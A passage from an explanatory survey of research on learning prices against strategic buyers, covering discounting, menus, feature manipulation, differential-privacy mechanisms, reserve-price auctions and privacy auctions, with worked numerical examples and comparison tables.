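where m is the midpoint. A buyer who values the item at 0.7 would refuse a posted price of 0.75, but here she pays 0.25 for half of it. Whichever option she takes, the seller loses an amount of order δ per round.

The seller repeats the same menu throughout a phase. If the buyer switches options during the phase, the seller permanently stops selling to her. To mislead the seller, she therefore has to take the worse option every time. After the phase, the seller narrows its range for her valuation to 0.5 to 0.8125 if she took half the item, or 0.6875 to 1 if she took all of it. A valuation between 0.6875 and 0.8125 is in both ranges, so neither choice can mislead the seller.

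Any other buyer loses at least 0.031 per round by choosing the wrong option. If γ = 0.9 and the phase lasts 34 rounds, her discounted loss is at least 0.30. The discount factors for all later rounds add up to about 0.28, so even if lying gained her 1 in each of those rounds, she would lose more than she gained.

Each phase shrinks the range to at most five eighths of its previous width. Later phases are longer, but their length grows only in proportion to log(1/δ), so the loss per phase shrinks quickly. The losses from all phases add up to a constant multiple of T_γ, however many rounds there are. This matches the lower bound of order T_γ, which also applies to menus.

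The table compares the bounds for a fixed valuation and geometric discounting, ignoring constants.

| Method | Regret | Regret when γ is fixed | Seller must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | T_γ · √T | √T | T |
| Monotone with tuned steps | √(T_γ · T) | √T | T and γ |
| Penalised search | T_γ · log T · log log T | log T · log log T | T and an upper limit on γ |
| Drutsa's search | T_γ · log T_γ · log log T | log log T | An upper limit on γ |
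| Delayed binary search | log T + T_γ · log T_γ | log T | T and γ |
| Two-option menu | T_γ | Constant | γ |
| Lower bound for posted prices | The larger of T_γ and log log T | log log T | |

### Asking for the valuation directly

Economists often study a version of this problem in which the seller asks the buyer for her valuation at the start and commits to a schedule of items and payments for each possible answer. The buyer can leave at any time. The schedules must make honesty her best choice and give an honest buyer no reason to leave early. Zuo proves that the most the seller can earn is the same whether he asks for the valuation directly or offers menus that adapt to the buyer's choices.

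The seller can turn the menus into a questionnaire by asking the buyer for her valuation and assigning her the schedule of choices that a buyer with that valuation would make from the menus. As in the proof of the T_γ lower bound, a false report can't help her because it only lets her imitate another buyer.

The other direction is harder because a seller using a questionnaire can charge two buyers different amounts for the same item, while a menu has only one price for each option. Suppose one buyer would pay 0.3 for the first item and another would pay 0.5. With a menu, the seller charges both 0.3 and collects the remaining 0.2 from the second buyer in the next round, with interest. If γ = 0.9, she then pays an extra 0.222, which is equivalent to 0.2 after discounting. The seller doesn't discount, so it earns 0.022 more.

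The seller repeats this adjustment round by round. In the last round, buyers who have made the same choices and receive the same share must face the same price, since otherwise the one facing the higher price would have reported the other's valuation. The argument also works for posted prices, which are equivalent to questionnaires whose schedules give the buyer either the whole item or nothing in each round. Because questionnaires can do no better than menus, surveying customers can't bring the regret below order T_γ.

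### What the methods require

All these methods rely on the seller being more patient than the buyer. *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (Vanunts and Drutsa, 2018) studies a seller who knows how valuations are distributed and wants to maximize average revenue. If both sides are equally patient, a constant price is again optimal, but so is a "big deal", in which the buyer pays for all the items in advance or gets none. For ten items without discounting, and valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, a constant price of 0.5 and a single payment of 5 both earn 2.5 on average.

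If the seller is less patient, the big deal is better than a constant price because the money arrives at once. If the buyer is less patient, varying the price over time can earn more than keeping it constant. The best prices then depend on the distribution and on both sides' discounting, and in general Vanunts and Drutsa could find them only numerically. Some of their best algorithms are inconsistent in Drutsa's sense.

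A seller who is more patient than the buyer can also profit in ways unrelated to learning. Zuo points out that such a seller could lend the buyer 1 in the first round and collect 1/γ^(T−1) in the last. With γ = 0.9 and 100 rounds, the repayment is about 34,000. Zuo's model excludes such loans by letting the buyer leave whenever she likes.

Many business customers are probably too patient for these methods. For a company that discounts by 5% a year and receives one offer a day, Haghtalab and colleagues' formula requires a delay of about 96,000 offers, or more than 260 years, to keep the company's answers honest to within 0.01. They suggest that buyers may also discount later rounds because they might leave and be replaced by others from the same population. The seller would still earn money from the replacements, so it can be more patient than any single buyer. But a replacement may have a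 different valuation, so this explanation suits the methods for varying valuations better than those for a fixed one.

The seller must also carry out its threats. In the first phase of Drutsa's search, the buyer in the running example refuses a price of 1, and the seller has to repeat that price 28 more times even though the buyer would pay 0.5. A manager who saw the lost sales might give in, and a buyer who expected this would have less reason to answer honestly. Zuo's method is even harsher, because a single switch between options ends all future sales. Software can follow such a rule automatically, but it would also cut off a customer who clicked the wrong option by mistake.

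Most of the methods also assume that the valuation never changes. Phased and the delayed method for varying valuations allow random variation, but only around a fixed demand curve. If an honest buyer's valuation rises from 0.7 to 0.8 during a phase of Zuo's method, she prefers the whole item to half of it, but she has to keep taking half until the phase ends or lose the seller for good.

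## Buyers who change the personal details that set their price

If a seller looks at a buyer's personal details before choosing a price, the buyer may be able to pay less by changing those details first. This can work even for someone who visits only once and so can't lower later prices by refusing an offer. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the hardware chain Home Depot, which charged Android users more. A shopper could avoid the higher price with a browser plug-in that disguises her device. Similarly, a borrower may overstate her income or pay an appraiser to overvalue her house. None of these changes affects what the purchase is worth to the buyer.

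### The best alteration

As in the query market, Liu and colleagues assume that a valuation is a weighted sum of features plus random noise, but here the features x are the buyer's own details, and the seller sees only what she reports. Without the noise, her valuation is u = α + βᵀx, where β holds the weights and α is a constant. Let g(u) be the price that maximizes expected revenue from such a buyer. Changing her features from x to x̃ costs the buyer

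½ (x̃ − x)ᵀ A (x̃ − x),

where the matrix A describes how expensive each change is and how the changes interact. The cost may be time, paperwork or legal risk. It is quadratic, so an alteration twice as large costs four times as much. The buyer chooses the report that minimizes the price plus this cost, which gives

x̃ = x − A⁻¹β · g′(α + βᵀx̃),

where g′ is the rate at which the price rises with u. She alters a feature more if it is cheap to change or has a large effect on the price.

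Suppose there is one feature, with α = 0, β = 1 and A = 2, and the noise is evenly spread between −0.5 and 0.5. The best price is then g(u) = 0.25 + u/2. A buyer whose true feature is 1 has these options, among others:

| Reported feature | Price | Cost of altering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.0625 | 0.6875 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

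Her best report is 0.75. The model assumes that she acts as if she were certain to buy, but for about 19% of buyers with this feature, the item is worth less than 0.6875, and they would do better to leave without changing anything.

### Why trusting reports keeps losing revenue

A seller who believes the report charges this buyer 0.625 instead of 0.75. The share of buyers who accept rises from 75% to 87.5%, but average revenue per buyer falls from 0.5625 to 0.547. The seller loses about 0.016 per buyer, or 156 over 10,000 buyers and 15,600 over a million. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T when measured against a seller who knows the weights and every buyer's true features.

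More data doesn't help, because even a seller who knows the weights exactly will apply them to a feature of 0.75 when the true one is 1. Liu and colleagues prove that regret can be linear for a seller who learns the weights from truthful reports and then applies them to altered ones. They conclude that this policy is no better than random pricing, but that is true only of how fast regret grows. In the example, random prices between 0 and 1.5 would lose about 0.20 per buyer, 13 times as much as this policy.

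A seller who kept checking its predictions would also notice an error, because it expects 62.5% of these buyers to accept a price of 0.625 but 87.5% do. In this example, it could fix the error by adding 0.25 to every estimated valuation, because all buyers understate their feature by the same amount. With most other noise distributions, how much buyers alter their feature depends on their valuation, so a constant adjustment would still leave some loss.

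### Test periods and corrected prices

In Liu and colleagues' remedy, the seller first runs test periods with random prices that don't depend on the buyer's report, and announces this in advance. Altering a feature would then put the buyer to some trouble or expense without lowering her price, so she reports truthfully. The seller estimates the weights from these reports and the buyers' responses to the prices.

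Outside the test periods, the seller uses the reports but corrects for the expected alteration. It calculates the valuation that the report implies and adds

βᵀA⁻¹β · g′.

In the example, this is 1 × ½ × ½ = 0.25. The seller sees a report of 0.75, concludes that the true feature is 1, and charges 0.75.

The buyer has spent 0.0625 on an alteration that saved her nothing. In the model, she expects the seller to use her report without correcting it. Even if she knew about the correction, reporting honestly would not help her, because the seller would add 0.25 to her report of 1 and charge 0.875. Liu and Sun (2025), in *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers*, call this wasted effort a social loss. In the example, each buyer wastes four times as much as the seller gains from the correction.

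The regret depends on how many tests the seller runs. After n tests, the squared error in the estimated weights is about d/n, where d is the number of features. Revenue has a smooth peak as a function of price, so the loss on each later buyer is also about d/n. Over T buyers, the total loss is about n from the tests plus dT/n from later sales, which is smallest when n = √(dT). The regret then grows as √(dT), the rate that Liu and colleagues prove for a known alteration cost. Ignoring constants, this is 200 for four features and 10,000 buyers. If the seller instead runs √T tests regardless of the number of features, the regret grows as d√T, the rate in Rawat's survey, which is 400 in the same example. No policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T.

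The constant in the bound rises as altering features becomes cheaper. The seller must also know the noise distribution, and the main version of the method assumes that altering features costs every buyer the same.

### Learning the cost of altering from repeat buyers

A seller who doesn't know A can estimate A⁻¹β, which is all it needs for the correction, from people who buy both during a test period and outside one. If the same person reports a feature as 1 in a test and 0.75 later, she has changed it by 0.25. Dividing by g′ = ½ gives A⁻¹β = 0.5. With ten features, the seller has to estimate ten such numbers instead of the 55 separate entries of A.

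The regret bound is then of order d√T/τ, where τ is the share of buyers who appear in both kinds of period. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the method beat a policy that treated buyers' reports as true, even when τ was only 0.05%.

However, the seller also stores the features that people report in test periods and uses them to set their later prices. A buyer who expects to return therefore has a reason to lie in the test. In the example, reporting 0.75 would cost her 0.0625 once and save her 0.125 on every later purchase. As with false refusals by returning buyers, the method works only if buyers don't think this far ahead.

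Liu and colleagues also tested the method on 208,805 applications for car loans from 2002 to 2004. The records don't include responses to prices the applicants weren't offered, so the researchers simulated these with a fitted demand model. They also simulated applicants altering their details. Over 12,800 applications, regret rose much faster when the seller trusted the reported details than under the corrected policy. But the corrected policy was disruptive, because its schedule gave about 2,400 applicants a random price.

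The simulated applicants could alter all four features in the test: the loan amount, their credit score, a competitor's interest rate and the prime rate. A real applicant can't change the prime rate, which is a benchmark for the whole market, and the lender can check her credit score.

### Separating verified features from reported ones

*SALE* (Zou, Li and Zheng, October 2026) distinguishes features that the seller can verify from those it has to take on trust. A car insurer, for example, can look up a driver's past claims but may have to rely on her word for her mileage. The paper's method uses the verified features to avoid test prices that are obviously too high or too low for a particular buyer.

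Suppose prices can be anywhere from 0 to 10. A buyer's verified features add 5 to her valuation, and her reportable features could add between 0 and 1. Noise changes her valuation by at most 0.5 in either direction, and the seller allows another 0.25 each way for errors in its estimates. Her valuation must be between 4.25 and 6.75, so the seller draws the test price from that range. The range does not depend on what she reports, so she still has no reason to lie.

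The seller scores each answer so that the average score equals the valuation, as Xiao and colleagues' collector did to estimate privacy costs. In this example, a purchase scores 6.75 and a refusal scores 4.25. The seller can then estimate the weights without knowing the distribution of the noise, and afterwards estimate that distribution from the same tests. Outside the tests, it corrects reports as Liu and colleagues do, but only for the features that buyers can alter.

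The regret is of order T^((2m+3)/(4m+1)), up to logarithmic factors, where m ≥ 3 measures how smooth the noise distribution is. The exponent is about 0.69 for m = 3 and approaches ½ as m grows. Narrower test ranges reduce the constant but not the exponent. The method can also handle thousands of features if only a few affect valuations.

Zou and colleagues compared SALE with two other algorithms, running each simulation 100 times. Blind ETC-K uses the same estimates and corrections as SALE but draws test prices from the whole permitted range. RMLP-2 treats buyers' reports as accurate and assumes normally distributed noise. The table shows how much lower SALE's average regret was than Blind ETC-K's.

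| Simulation | Buyers | Reduction in regret |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 100 or 1,000 features, 80% verified | 819,000 | 33–48% |
| 50 features, 40 verified | 204,600 | 31–33% |
| 50 features, 10 verified | 204,600 | 15–17% |
| 50 features, 25 verified, unknown alteration cost | 204,600 | 17–21% |
| Car loans, 64 verified features and 2 reportable | 819,000 | 22.4% |

RMLP-2 had the highest regret in every simulation that included it, but only partly because it trusted buyers' reports. In a separate simulation, SALE's regret was about 49% lower than that of an otherwise identical method that assumed normal noise.

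Blind ETC-K's disadvantage depends on how wide the permitted price range is. In the first simulation, valuations were between 47 and 93 but prices could go up to 140, so Blind ETC-K made many offers that nobody would accept. In another simulation, with valuations between 40 and 60, SALE's final test ranges were at most about 30% as wide as the permitted range when the highest permitted price was 140, and 88% when it was 65. A seller who already has a good idea of the highest valuation would therefore gain less from SALE.

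A real seller would also easily spot the simulated alterations. In the first simulation, a reportable feature was always 1 or −1, but a buyer's best alteration added about 5 to it.

When the alteration cost was unknown and repeat buyers were rarest, SALE could compare the true and altered features of only about four people on average. Its regret was still about half that of RMLP-2. Four people were enough partly because all the simulated buyers had the same alteration costs, while real buyers' costs probably differ.

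### Hidden and deleted data

Customers can also withhold their details, and privacy rules may require a seller to delete old records. *Data Privacy in Pricing* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) shows that both can bias a seller's estimate of demand, because past prices depended on the missing details.

Suppose a shop charges richer customers 0.6 and poorer ones 0.4, and has an equal number of each. The share who buy at price p is 1.05 − p among the rich and 0.95 − p among the poor, so 45% of the rich buy at 0.6 and 55% of the poor buy at 0.4. Once the shop deletes customers' incomes from its records, raising the price from 0.4 to 0.6 seems to lose only 10% of visitors, when it would really lose 20%. The best single price calculated from a straight line through the two points is 0.75, but the true best price is 0.5.

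The error goes the other way for an inferior good, one that people buy less of as they get richer. If the two groups' demand curves are swapped and past prices stay the same, 35% buy at 0.6 and 65% at 0.4. Customers then seem more sensitive to price than they are, and the shop lowers its price to about 0.42. Chen and colleagues likewise find that the direction of the price change depends on whether the good is normal or inferior. The change is larger when the seller personalized its past prices more. If the shop in the example had assigned its two prices at random, deleting incomes would have caused no bias.

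When only some customers hide their data, prices move in opposite directions for those who hide it and those who don't. This can hurt people on low incomes who care about privacy. In the first example, a poorer customer whose income the shop knows should pay 0.475, but if she hides it, the shop may charge her the general price of 0.5.

A seller can estimate only roughly how uncertain its demand curve has become. Chen and colleagues warn that adjusting prices based on this estimate can increase the risk of large errors. New tests at random prices would remove the bias in the shop example, but the shop would lose some revenue during the tests.

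### What buyers know

A buyer can respond only to what she knows, and the models assume she knows how each feature affects the price. But New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act only requires businesses that use personal data to set prices to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The notice doesn't identify which details mattered. The requirement took effect on 10 November 2025, according to Regulatory Oversight's *New York Begins Enforcing Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act* (2025), and Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny* notes that insurers and federally regulated financial institutions are exempt. A federal judge dismissed a free-speech challenge from retailers in October 2025, as Stempel reported for Reuters. The retailers' appeal was pending in February 2026, when the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief defending the law.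 Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, lists bans on the practice in New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and Seattle, and reports that New York's city council passed one on 12 November 2026. The state legislature had passed a similar ban in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November.

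## Limiting one buyer's effect on later prices

Penalties and delays deter only impatient buyers from giving false answers. A seller with many customers can deter patient buyers too, by making each buyer's answer affect later prices so little that the buyer would lose more by lying than they would gain.

### Setting prices from earlier bids

In an online auction for a digital good, bidders arrive one at a time and submit sealed bids. The seller decides at once whether each bidder gets a copy and what she pays. *Incentive-compatible online auctions for digital goods* (Bar-Yossef, Hildrum and Wu, 2002) introduced this problem and showed that a one-time bidder always does best to bid honestly if, and only if, her price depends on earlier bids and not on her own. Her bid then decides only whether she buys, as with a posted price. If two winning bids led to different prices, she would submit whichever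 led to the lower price.

Sealed bids give the seller more information than responses to posted prices. Blum and colleagues proved revenue guarantees for both. Suppose valuations lie between 1 and 100, and the seller wants at least two thirds of what the best fixed price would earn. The guarantee for sealed bids applies once the best fixed price would earn about 35,000, while the guarantee for posted prices applies once it would earn about 61 million. However, online bidders may not trust a seller to set the price before reading their bids, and a posted price avoids that problem.

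Bidding honestly may no longer be a bidder's best strategy if she expects to return. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) describes a seller who charges 0.5 on the first day and then always charges the price that would have earned the most from all earlier bids. Suppose the first bidder values the item at 0.4. She won't buy at 0.5, so she loses nothing by bidding 0.01, and the next day's price falls to 0.01. The next bidder can win by bidding 0.01, whatever her valuation. If she also expects to return, she has no reason to bid more, and the price stays at 0.01.

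The seller is vulnerable because one bid can move later prices a long way and a false bid may cost the bidder nothing. Huang and colleagues use differential privacy to limit how much one bid affects later prices, and random prices to make false bids costly.

### How privacy limits the gain from lying

Suppose the seller adds enough randomness that changing one bid multiplies the probability of any sequence of later prices by at most e^ε. To find a buyer's expected future surplus, multiply the probability of each sequence by the surplus it would give her and add up the results. Her surplus is never negative, because she can refuse any price above her valuation. A lie can therefore raise the total by a factor of at most e^ε. If honesty would earn her an expected future surplus of S, a lie gains her at most

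(e^ε − 1) · S.

With ε = 0.01 and S = 10, a buyer can gain at most about 0.1 from later prices by lying. This limit prevents large lies when the seller posts prices, because a buyer who refuses a price p below her valuation v immediately loses v − p. She therefore refuses falsely only if p is within about 0.1 of v.

Huang and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. Differential privacy compares two records that differ in a single bid. But if one lie changes the next price, it may also change later buyers' bids, so the two records could differ in many places.

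The seller can limit one buyer's effect on later prices by storing past revenues only as noisy totals. Once a buyer has bid, her bid affects later prices only through these totals, which are private even if later buyers react to the prices. The proof also requires that bidders can't see bids or outcomes from days when they weren't present, because otherwise they could respond to her bid directly.

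The seller needs an updated total every day. An early bid is part of every later total, so adding separate noise to each total would require a lot of noise. Huang and colleagues instead add noise to sums over blocks of days, then add these sums together to get each total. The total for the first 14 days, for example, combines the sums for days 1 to 8, 9 to 12, and 13 to 14. Over 10,000 days, each bid enters at most 14 of these sums, which means they need much less noise.

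### Making false bids costly

With sealed bids, the seller also has to make lying costly. It can do this by occasionally replacing the usual price with a random one between 0 and 1. If a buyer bids d less than her valuation, the random price falls between the two with probability d. She then misses a purchase that would have gained her d/2 on average. If the seller uses a random price with probability λ, underbidding by d costs her

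λd²/2

on average. Overbidding by d costs the same, because she sometimes has to buy at a price above her valuation.

A lie can pay only if this cost is less than the possible future gain, so its size is at most

d = √(2(e^ε − 1)S/λ).

With λ = 0.1, even a buyer with a valuation of 1 loses only 0.05 by bidding 0. A privacy level of ε = 0.01 is too weak to prevent this, because she might gain 0.1 from that lie. With ε = 0.0001, she can gain at most 0.001, so she won't misstate her valuation by more than 0.14.

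This protection costs the seller revenue in three ways. If valuations are evenly spread, a random price earns 1/6 on average, while the best price earns 1/4. Bids that are too low by up to d can cost the seller up to d per buyer. The noise makes it harder to identify the best price, which costs about 1/ε in total.

To balance these costs, the seller can use one number, α, as both the probability of a random price and the largest lie it tolerates. A lie of size α then costs the buyer α³/2, so ε must be about α³/(2S). The noise costs the seller about S/α³, and the other losses are about αT. The two are equal when α = (S/T)^(1/4), which gives a regret of about S^(1/4) · T^(3/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. With S = 10, the regret is about 1,800 over 10,000 rounds, in which the best fixed price would earn 2,500, and about 56,000 over a million rounds, in which it would earn 250,000.

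Huang and colleagues prove this growth rate for any sequence of valuations, provided that buyers are impatient or that each takes part in only a small share of the rounds. The same rate holds for posted prices, where each false answer costs the buyer more. The privacy guarantee can therefore be weaker, but the seller learns less from each answer. As in Exp3, a sale at a rarely posted price gets a large weight, so hiding it takes more noise.

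### Exact honesty with a finite list of valuations

Huh and Kandasamy (2024), in *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning*, make honesty exactly optimal by assuming that valuations come from a finite list. If the valuations are 0.1 apart, the smallest lie costs a buyer 0.005 whenever the seller uses a random price. The seller can choose its privacy level so that no lie gains that much.

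The method chooses the usual price with Hedge, a relative of Exp3 for sellers who see full bids. Hedge weights each price by exp(ηG), where η is the learning rate and G is what the price would have earned from past bids. One bid changes G by at most 1, so it changes the probability of choosing any given price next by a factor of at most e^(2η). Choosing prices at random this way already provides some privacy, so the seller doesn't need to add noise.

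This is a weaker form of privacy because it covers each price separately, and someone who saw many prices could combine them. Huh and Kandasamy work backwards from the last round to show that it is still enough to prevent lying. A lie in the last round can't bring any later gain. If a buyer will be honest in that round, a lie in the round before changes only one bid in the record used to set the last price, so it can gain her very little. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, provided other buyers are honest. The argument works even if everyone can see all past bids.

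For a fixed list of valuations, the regret is of order √(ST), which grows more slowly than Huang and colleagues' bound. Huh and Kandasamy note that Huang and colleagues' analysis would give a similar rate under the same assumption.

The constants are large, though. With ten possible valuations, S = 10 and a 10% chance of a random price, deterring the smallest lie requires a learning rate of about 0.000025. Hedge may then lose up to about 92,000 in revenue while learning, so the guarantee is of little use until there are several hundred thousand sales.

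The theorem shows that a buyer does best to be honest if all the others are, but it doesn't rule out another equilibrium in which several buyers lie.

### The Sparse Update Mechanism

Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, give a guarantee that covers every Nash equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no buyer can gain by changing only her own strategy. Their Sparse Update Mechanism ignores most bids when learning. In each round, the seller takes these steps:

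1. Before seeing the item's features, privately choose a pricing formula with a learning algorithm such as Hedge. With probability α, choose a random price instead.
2. Show the buyer the features and collect her sealed bid.
3. Reveal the price, and sell if the bid is at least that high.
4. With a small probability ρ, pass the bid to the learning algorithm. Otherwise, never use it again.

A lie can affect later prices only if the seller selects that bid. If the buyer's discount factor is 0.9, even a selected lie can change her future surplus by at most 18, so the expected gain is at most 18ρ. Because of the random prices, a lie of size d costs her about αd²/2. Huh and Kandasamy set ρ low enough that in every equilibrium, each bid is within α/4 of the buyer's true valuation.

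The proof doesn't assume that other buyers are honest. Any buyer who bids far from her valuation could instead bid honestly in that round, then carry on as if she had lied. If the seller doesn't select the bid, this change has no effect on later rounds, whatever strategies the others follow. She therefore gains more on average from honesty now than she could lose later, so the original lie can't be part of an equilibrium. This requires that other buyers can't see her bid or whether she bought.

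The benchmark is the best fixed formula that sets the price as a weighted sum of the item's features plus a constant, or zero if the sum is negative. Buyers' valuations don't have to follow such a formula, unlike in the query market. With Hedge, regret is of order

(1/α + α^(−5/2) · √(γ/(1 − γ))) · √(T log(T/α)) + αT,

where γ is the highest discount factor among the buyers. For a fixed α, the last term grows in proportion to T, so the average loss doesn't shrink to zero. The proof allows a permanent loss of up to about 2α per round. With α = 0.1, that is 0.2, compared with the 0.25 that the best price earns when valuations are evenly spread.

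Learning is also extremely slow at the settings used in the proof. With α = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the seller learns from about one bid in 18 million. A real seller would have to learn from far more of the bids and rely on buyers being less calculating than the theory assumes.

The running time is even less practical. The seller can't list every possible formula, so it builds each candidate by combining the features of up to about 256/α² past items. With α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, there are more than 10^47,000 candidates. The running time is polynomial in T for any fixed α, but the exponent grows like 1/α².

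Strategic buyers aren't the main reason for this, because Huh and Kandasamy prove that even with honest bids, no polynomial-time algorithm that uses such formulas can guarantee regret that grows as a power of T below 1. The proof assumes that randomized algorithms can't solve all NP problems efficiently, which most computer scientists think is true. A seller could avoid the problem by choosing from a short list of prices, since sparse updating works with any algorithm of this kind.

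### Auctions with a few bidders

These methods are harder to use when bidders compete for limited copies, because one bid can immediately change who wins and what the others pay. Huang and colleagues also cover this case, but their guarantee requires a very large market. If each bidder takes part on at most 10 days and the seller tolerates losing about 10% of the maximum revenue, the market must have at least 10 million bidders a day, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With fewer bidders, the guarantee would require more copies than there are bidders.

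Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, study second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or her reserve price, whichever is higher. In their method, the seller sets each bidder's reserve price using only the other bidders' past bids, so she can't lower her own reserve by bidding low. The method works with as few as two bidders.

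A buyer might still bid too high to raise her rivals' reserve prices. Suppose she values an item at 0.6 and her rival values it at 0.9, but her past bids have pushed the rival's reserve to 0.95. If the seller excluded the rival and sold to the next bidder, she would get the item. In Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's design, the seller therefore sells only to the highest bidder, and nobody gets the item if that bidder doesn't meet their own reserve.

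With this rule, honest bidding is an equilibrium even for perfectly patient bidders, and average revenue approaches that of the best auction for a seller who knows the distribution of valuations. The main assumption is that all bidders' valuations come from the same distribution in every round. If the distributions differ slightly, the loss grows only with the square of the difference. But if one bidder is a bank and the others are charities, the seller can learn little from the charities' bids about what the bank would pay.

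Drutsa's *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) studies bidders whose valuations differ but stay fixed over time. A bidder can't predict what her rivals will do, which makes her harder to learn about than a single buyer. Drutsa's seller therefore deals with one bidder at a time and gives the others reserve prices so high that they will never buy. If the discount factor is at most 0.9, a price of 10 is high enough, because a bidder who bought once would lose at least 9 and could gain at most 9 later.

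The seller applies a version of Drutsa's earlier single-buyer search to each bidder in turn, gradually dropping bidders whose valuations appear to be below the highest. Over T rounds, the seller's regret compared with charging the highest valuation every round is of order log log T. Because a bidder's own answers still determine her price, the method works only with impatient bidders.

### What the noise does for buyers' privacy

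Learned prices can reveal what other people buy. *Privacy-Preserving Dynamic Personalized Pricing with Demand Learning* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2020) gives the example of a medicine whose price rises when sales increase. Someone who places orders just before and just after another customer may be able to tell from the two prices whether she bought it, and so guess her illness. If the seller charges similar customers similar prices, an observer can also test guesses about her personal details.

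A personalized price has to depend on the customer's details, so Chen and colleagues limit only how much her details and purchase affect later customers' prices. If customers' details can follow any pattern, the method's regret is of order √(d³T)/ε, where d is the number of features in the demand model. If the details are independent draws from one distribution, regret is of order d√T + d²/ε². The table shows both for four features, ignoring constants and logarithms.

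| Customers' details | Rounds | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pattern | 10,000 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Any pattern | 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| Independent draws | 10,000 | 416 | 2,000 |
| Independent draws | 1,000,000 | 4,016 | 5,600 |

With independent draws, the cost of privacy doesn't grow with the number of customers, so a large seller can protect their privacy at little cost per sale. Preventing manipulation takes much stronger privacy. At ε = 0.01, the level that kept false refusals within 0.1 of the valuation, the formula for independent draws gives a cost of 164,000 over a million rounds.

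A method that prevents lying may still provide little privacy. In the Sparse Update Mechanism, most bids have no effect on later prices, but a selected bid may affect them a great deal. This discourages lying, because a buyer can't know whether the seller will select her bid, but it doesn't protect the privacy of the few buyers whose bids are selected.

Customers who don't trust the seller can add noise to their answers themselves, as in Xiao and colleagues' data market, where regret grows like T^(5/6). This local privacy makes learning much slower. With ε = 0.1, a customer gives her true answer only 52.5% of the time. A difference in demand between two prices then looks about a twentieth of its real size, so the seller needs about 400 times as many customers to measure it. With ε = 1, the seller needs about five times as many.

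Local privacy can also make manipulation easier if customers control the noise. To correct for the noise at ε = 0.1, the seller has to give each answer about 20 times its normal weight, so a customer who skips the noise and always sends the answer that suits her has far more influence than she would without the privacy system.

### Large buyers and fake accounts

Limiting each buyer's effect works poorly if one buyer makes a large share of the purchases. Zuo's bound shows that the loss can grow in proportion to T when there is a single patient buyer.

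Much smaller buyers can also be a problem. If the most frequent buyer is patient and takes part in a share s of all rounds, Huang and colleagues' bound allows an average loss of about s^(1/4) per round. For a buyer who takes part in 1% of the rounds, that is 0.32, more than the 0.25 that the best price earns. The bound falls below 0.25 only if no buyer takes part in more than about 0.4% of the rounds.

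Buyers who work together can gain more from each lie. Suppose five companies each expect a future surplus of 10 and ε is 0.01. If each acts alone, it falsely refuses a price only when that price is within about 0.1 of its valuation. If they coordinate, each refusal can lower prices for all five, whose combined future surplus is 50, so they gain by refusing prices up to 0.5 below their valuations. A Nash equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because it only means that no buyer can gain by changing strategy alone.

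One buyer can do the same with several accounts. The proofs rely on a limit on how often each person takes part, but a seller may be able to count only accounts. Extra accounts also let their owner see prices and outcomes that Huang and colleagues assume are hidden from her. With Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's method, she could lower her main account's reserve price by bidding low from a second account.

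Bids from fake accounts may also cost nothing. A company that needs only one copy of a dataset can bid 0 from its other accounts without losing anything, even when the seller uses a random price. With ε = 0.01, a hundred such bids can change the probabilities of later prices by a factor of up to 2.7. Sparse updating doesn't help, because if a tenth of all bids are fake, about a tenth of the selected bids will be fake too. Charging for each account would make fake bids costly but might drive away honest customers, and checking identities would give the seller more personal data to protect.

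## Paying data owners who may misstate their costs or their data

A collector that makes each data owner a single take-it-or-leave-it offer gets honest answers, but it can't tell which owners would have accepted less. If it asks owners for their costs instead, it can buy from whoever offers the best value. Owners then have a reason to overstate their costs, and some may also deliver poor or invented data.

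### Auctions for privacy

In *Selling Privacy at Auction*, Ghosh and Roth (2010) study an analyst who wants to know how many people in a group have a trait, such as an embarrassing medical condition. A hospital already holds the records, so nobody can lie about her health, but each person can lie about her privacy cost. That cost might be v · ε, where ε is the differential privacy parameter for the use of her record and v is a value only she knows.

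They show that an accurate estimate requires a little privacy from almost everyone. With 1,000 patients, the analyst can buy from the 900 with the lowest costs, count how many of them have the condition, add 50 as a guess for the other 100, and add random noise with an average size of 100. The noise limits ε to 0.01 for each seller. The guess is off by at most 50 and the noise exceeds 110 only a third of the time, so the estimate is usually within 160 of the truth. That error is large for 1,000 patients, but if the analyst left out 100 of 100,000 patients, the same error would be only 0.16% of the total.

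Apart from constant factors, no private method can match this accuracy while buying less. Random sampling doesn't help, because everyone who might be sampled loses some privacy.

The analyst can therefore hold an auction in which the 900 patients with the lowest reported costs each receive the cost reported by the 901st. If v rises in equal steps from 0.1 to 100, each seller gets 0.901 and the total is about 811. A seller can't raise her payment by overstating her cost, because the payment depends on someone else's report. Ghosh and Roth prove that no truthful auction that pays all sellers the same price can buy from 900 people for less. They also give an auction for an analyst with a fixed budget. With a budget of 400, it would buy from 828 patients, and the error would rise from 160 to about 275.

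### When a cost reveals the data

This auction pays people for the use of their records but not for what their reported costs reveal. Ghosh and Roth give the example of a woman who asks a much higher price for her privacy after visiting an oncologist, so that her price alone suggests she is ill.

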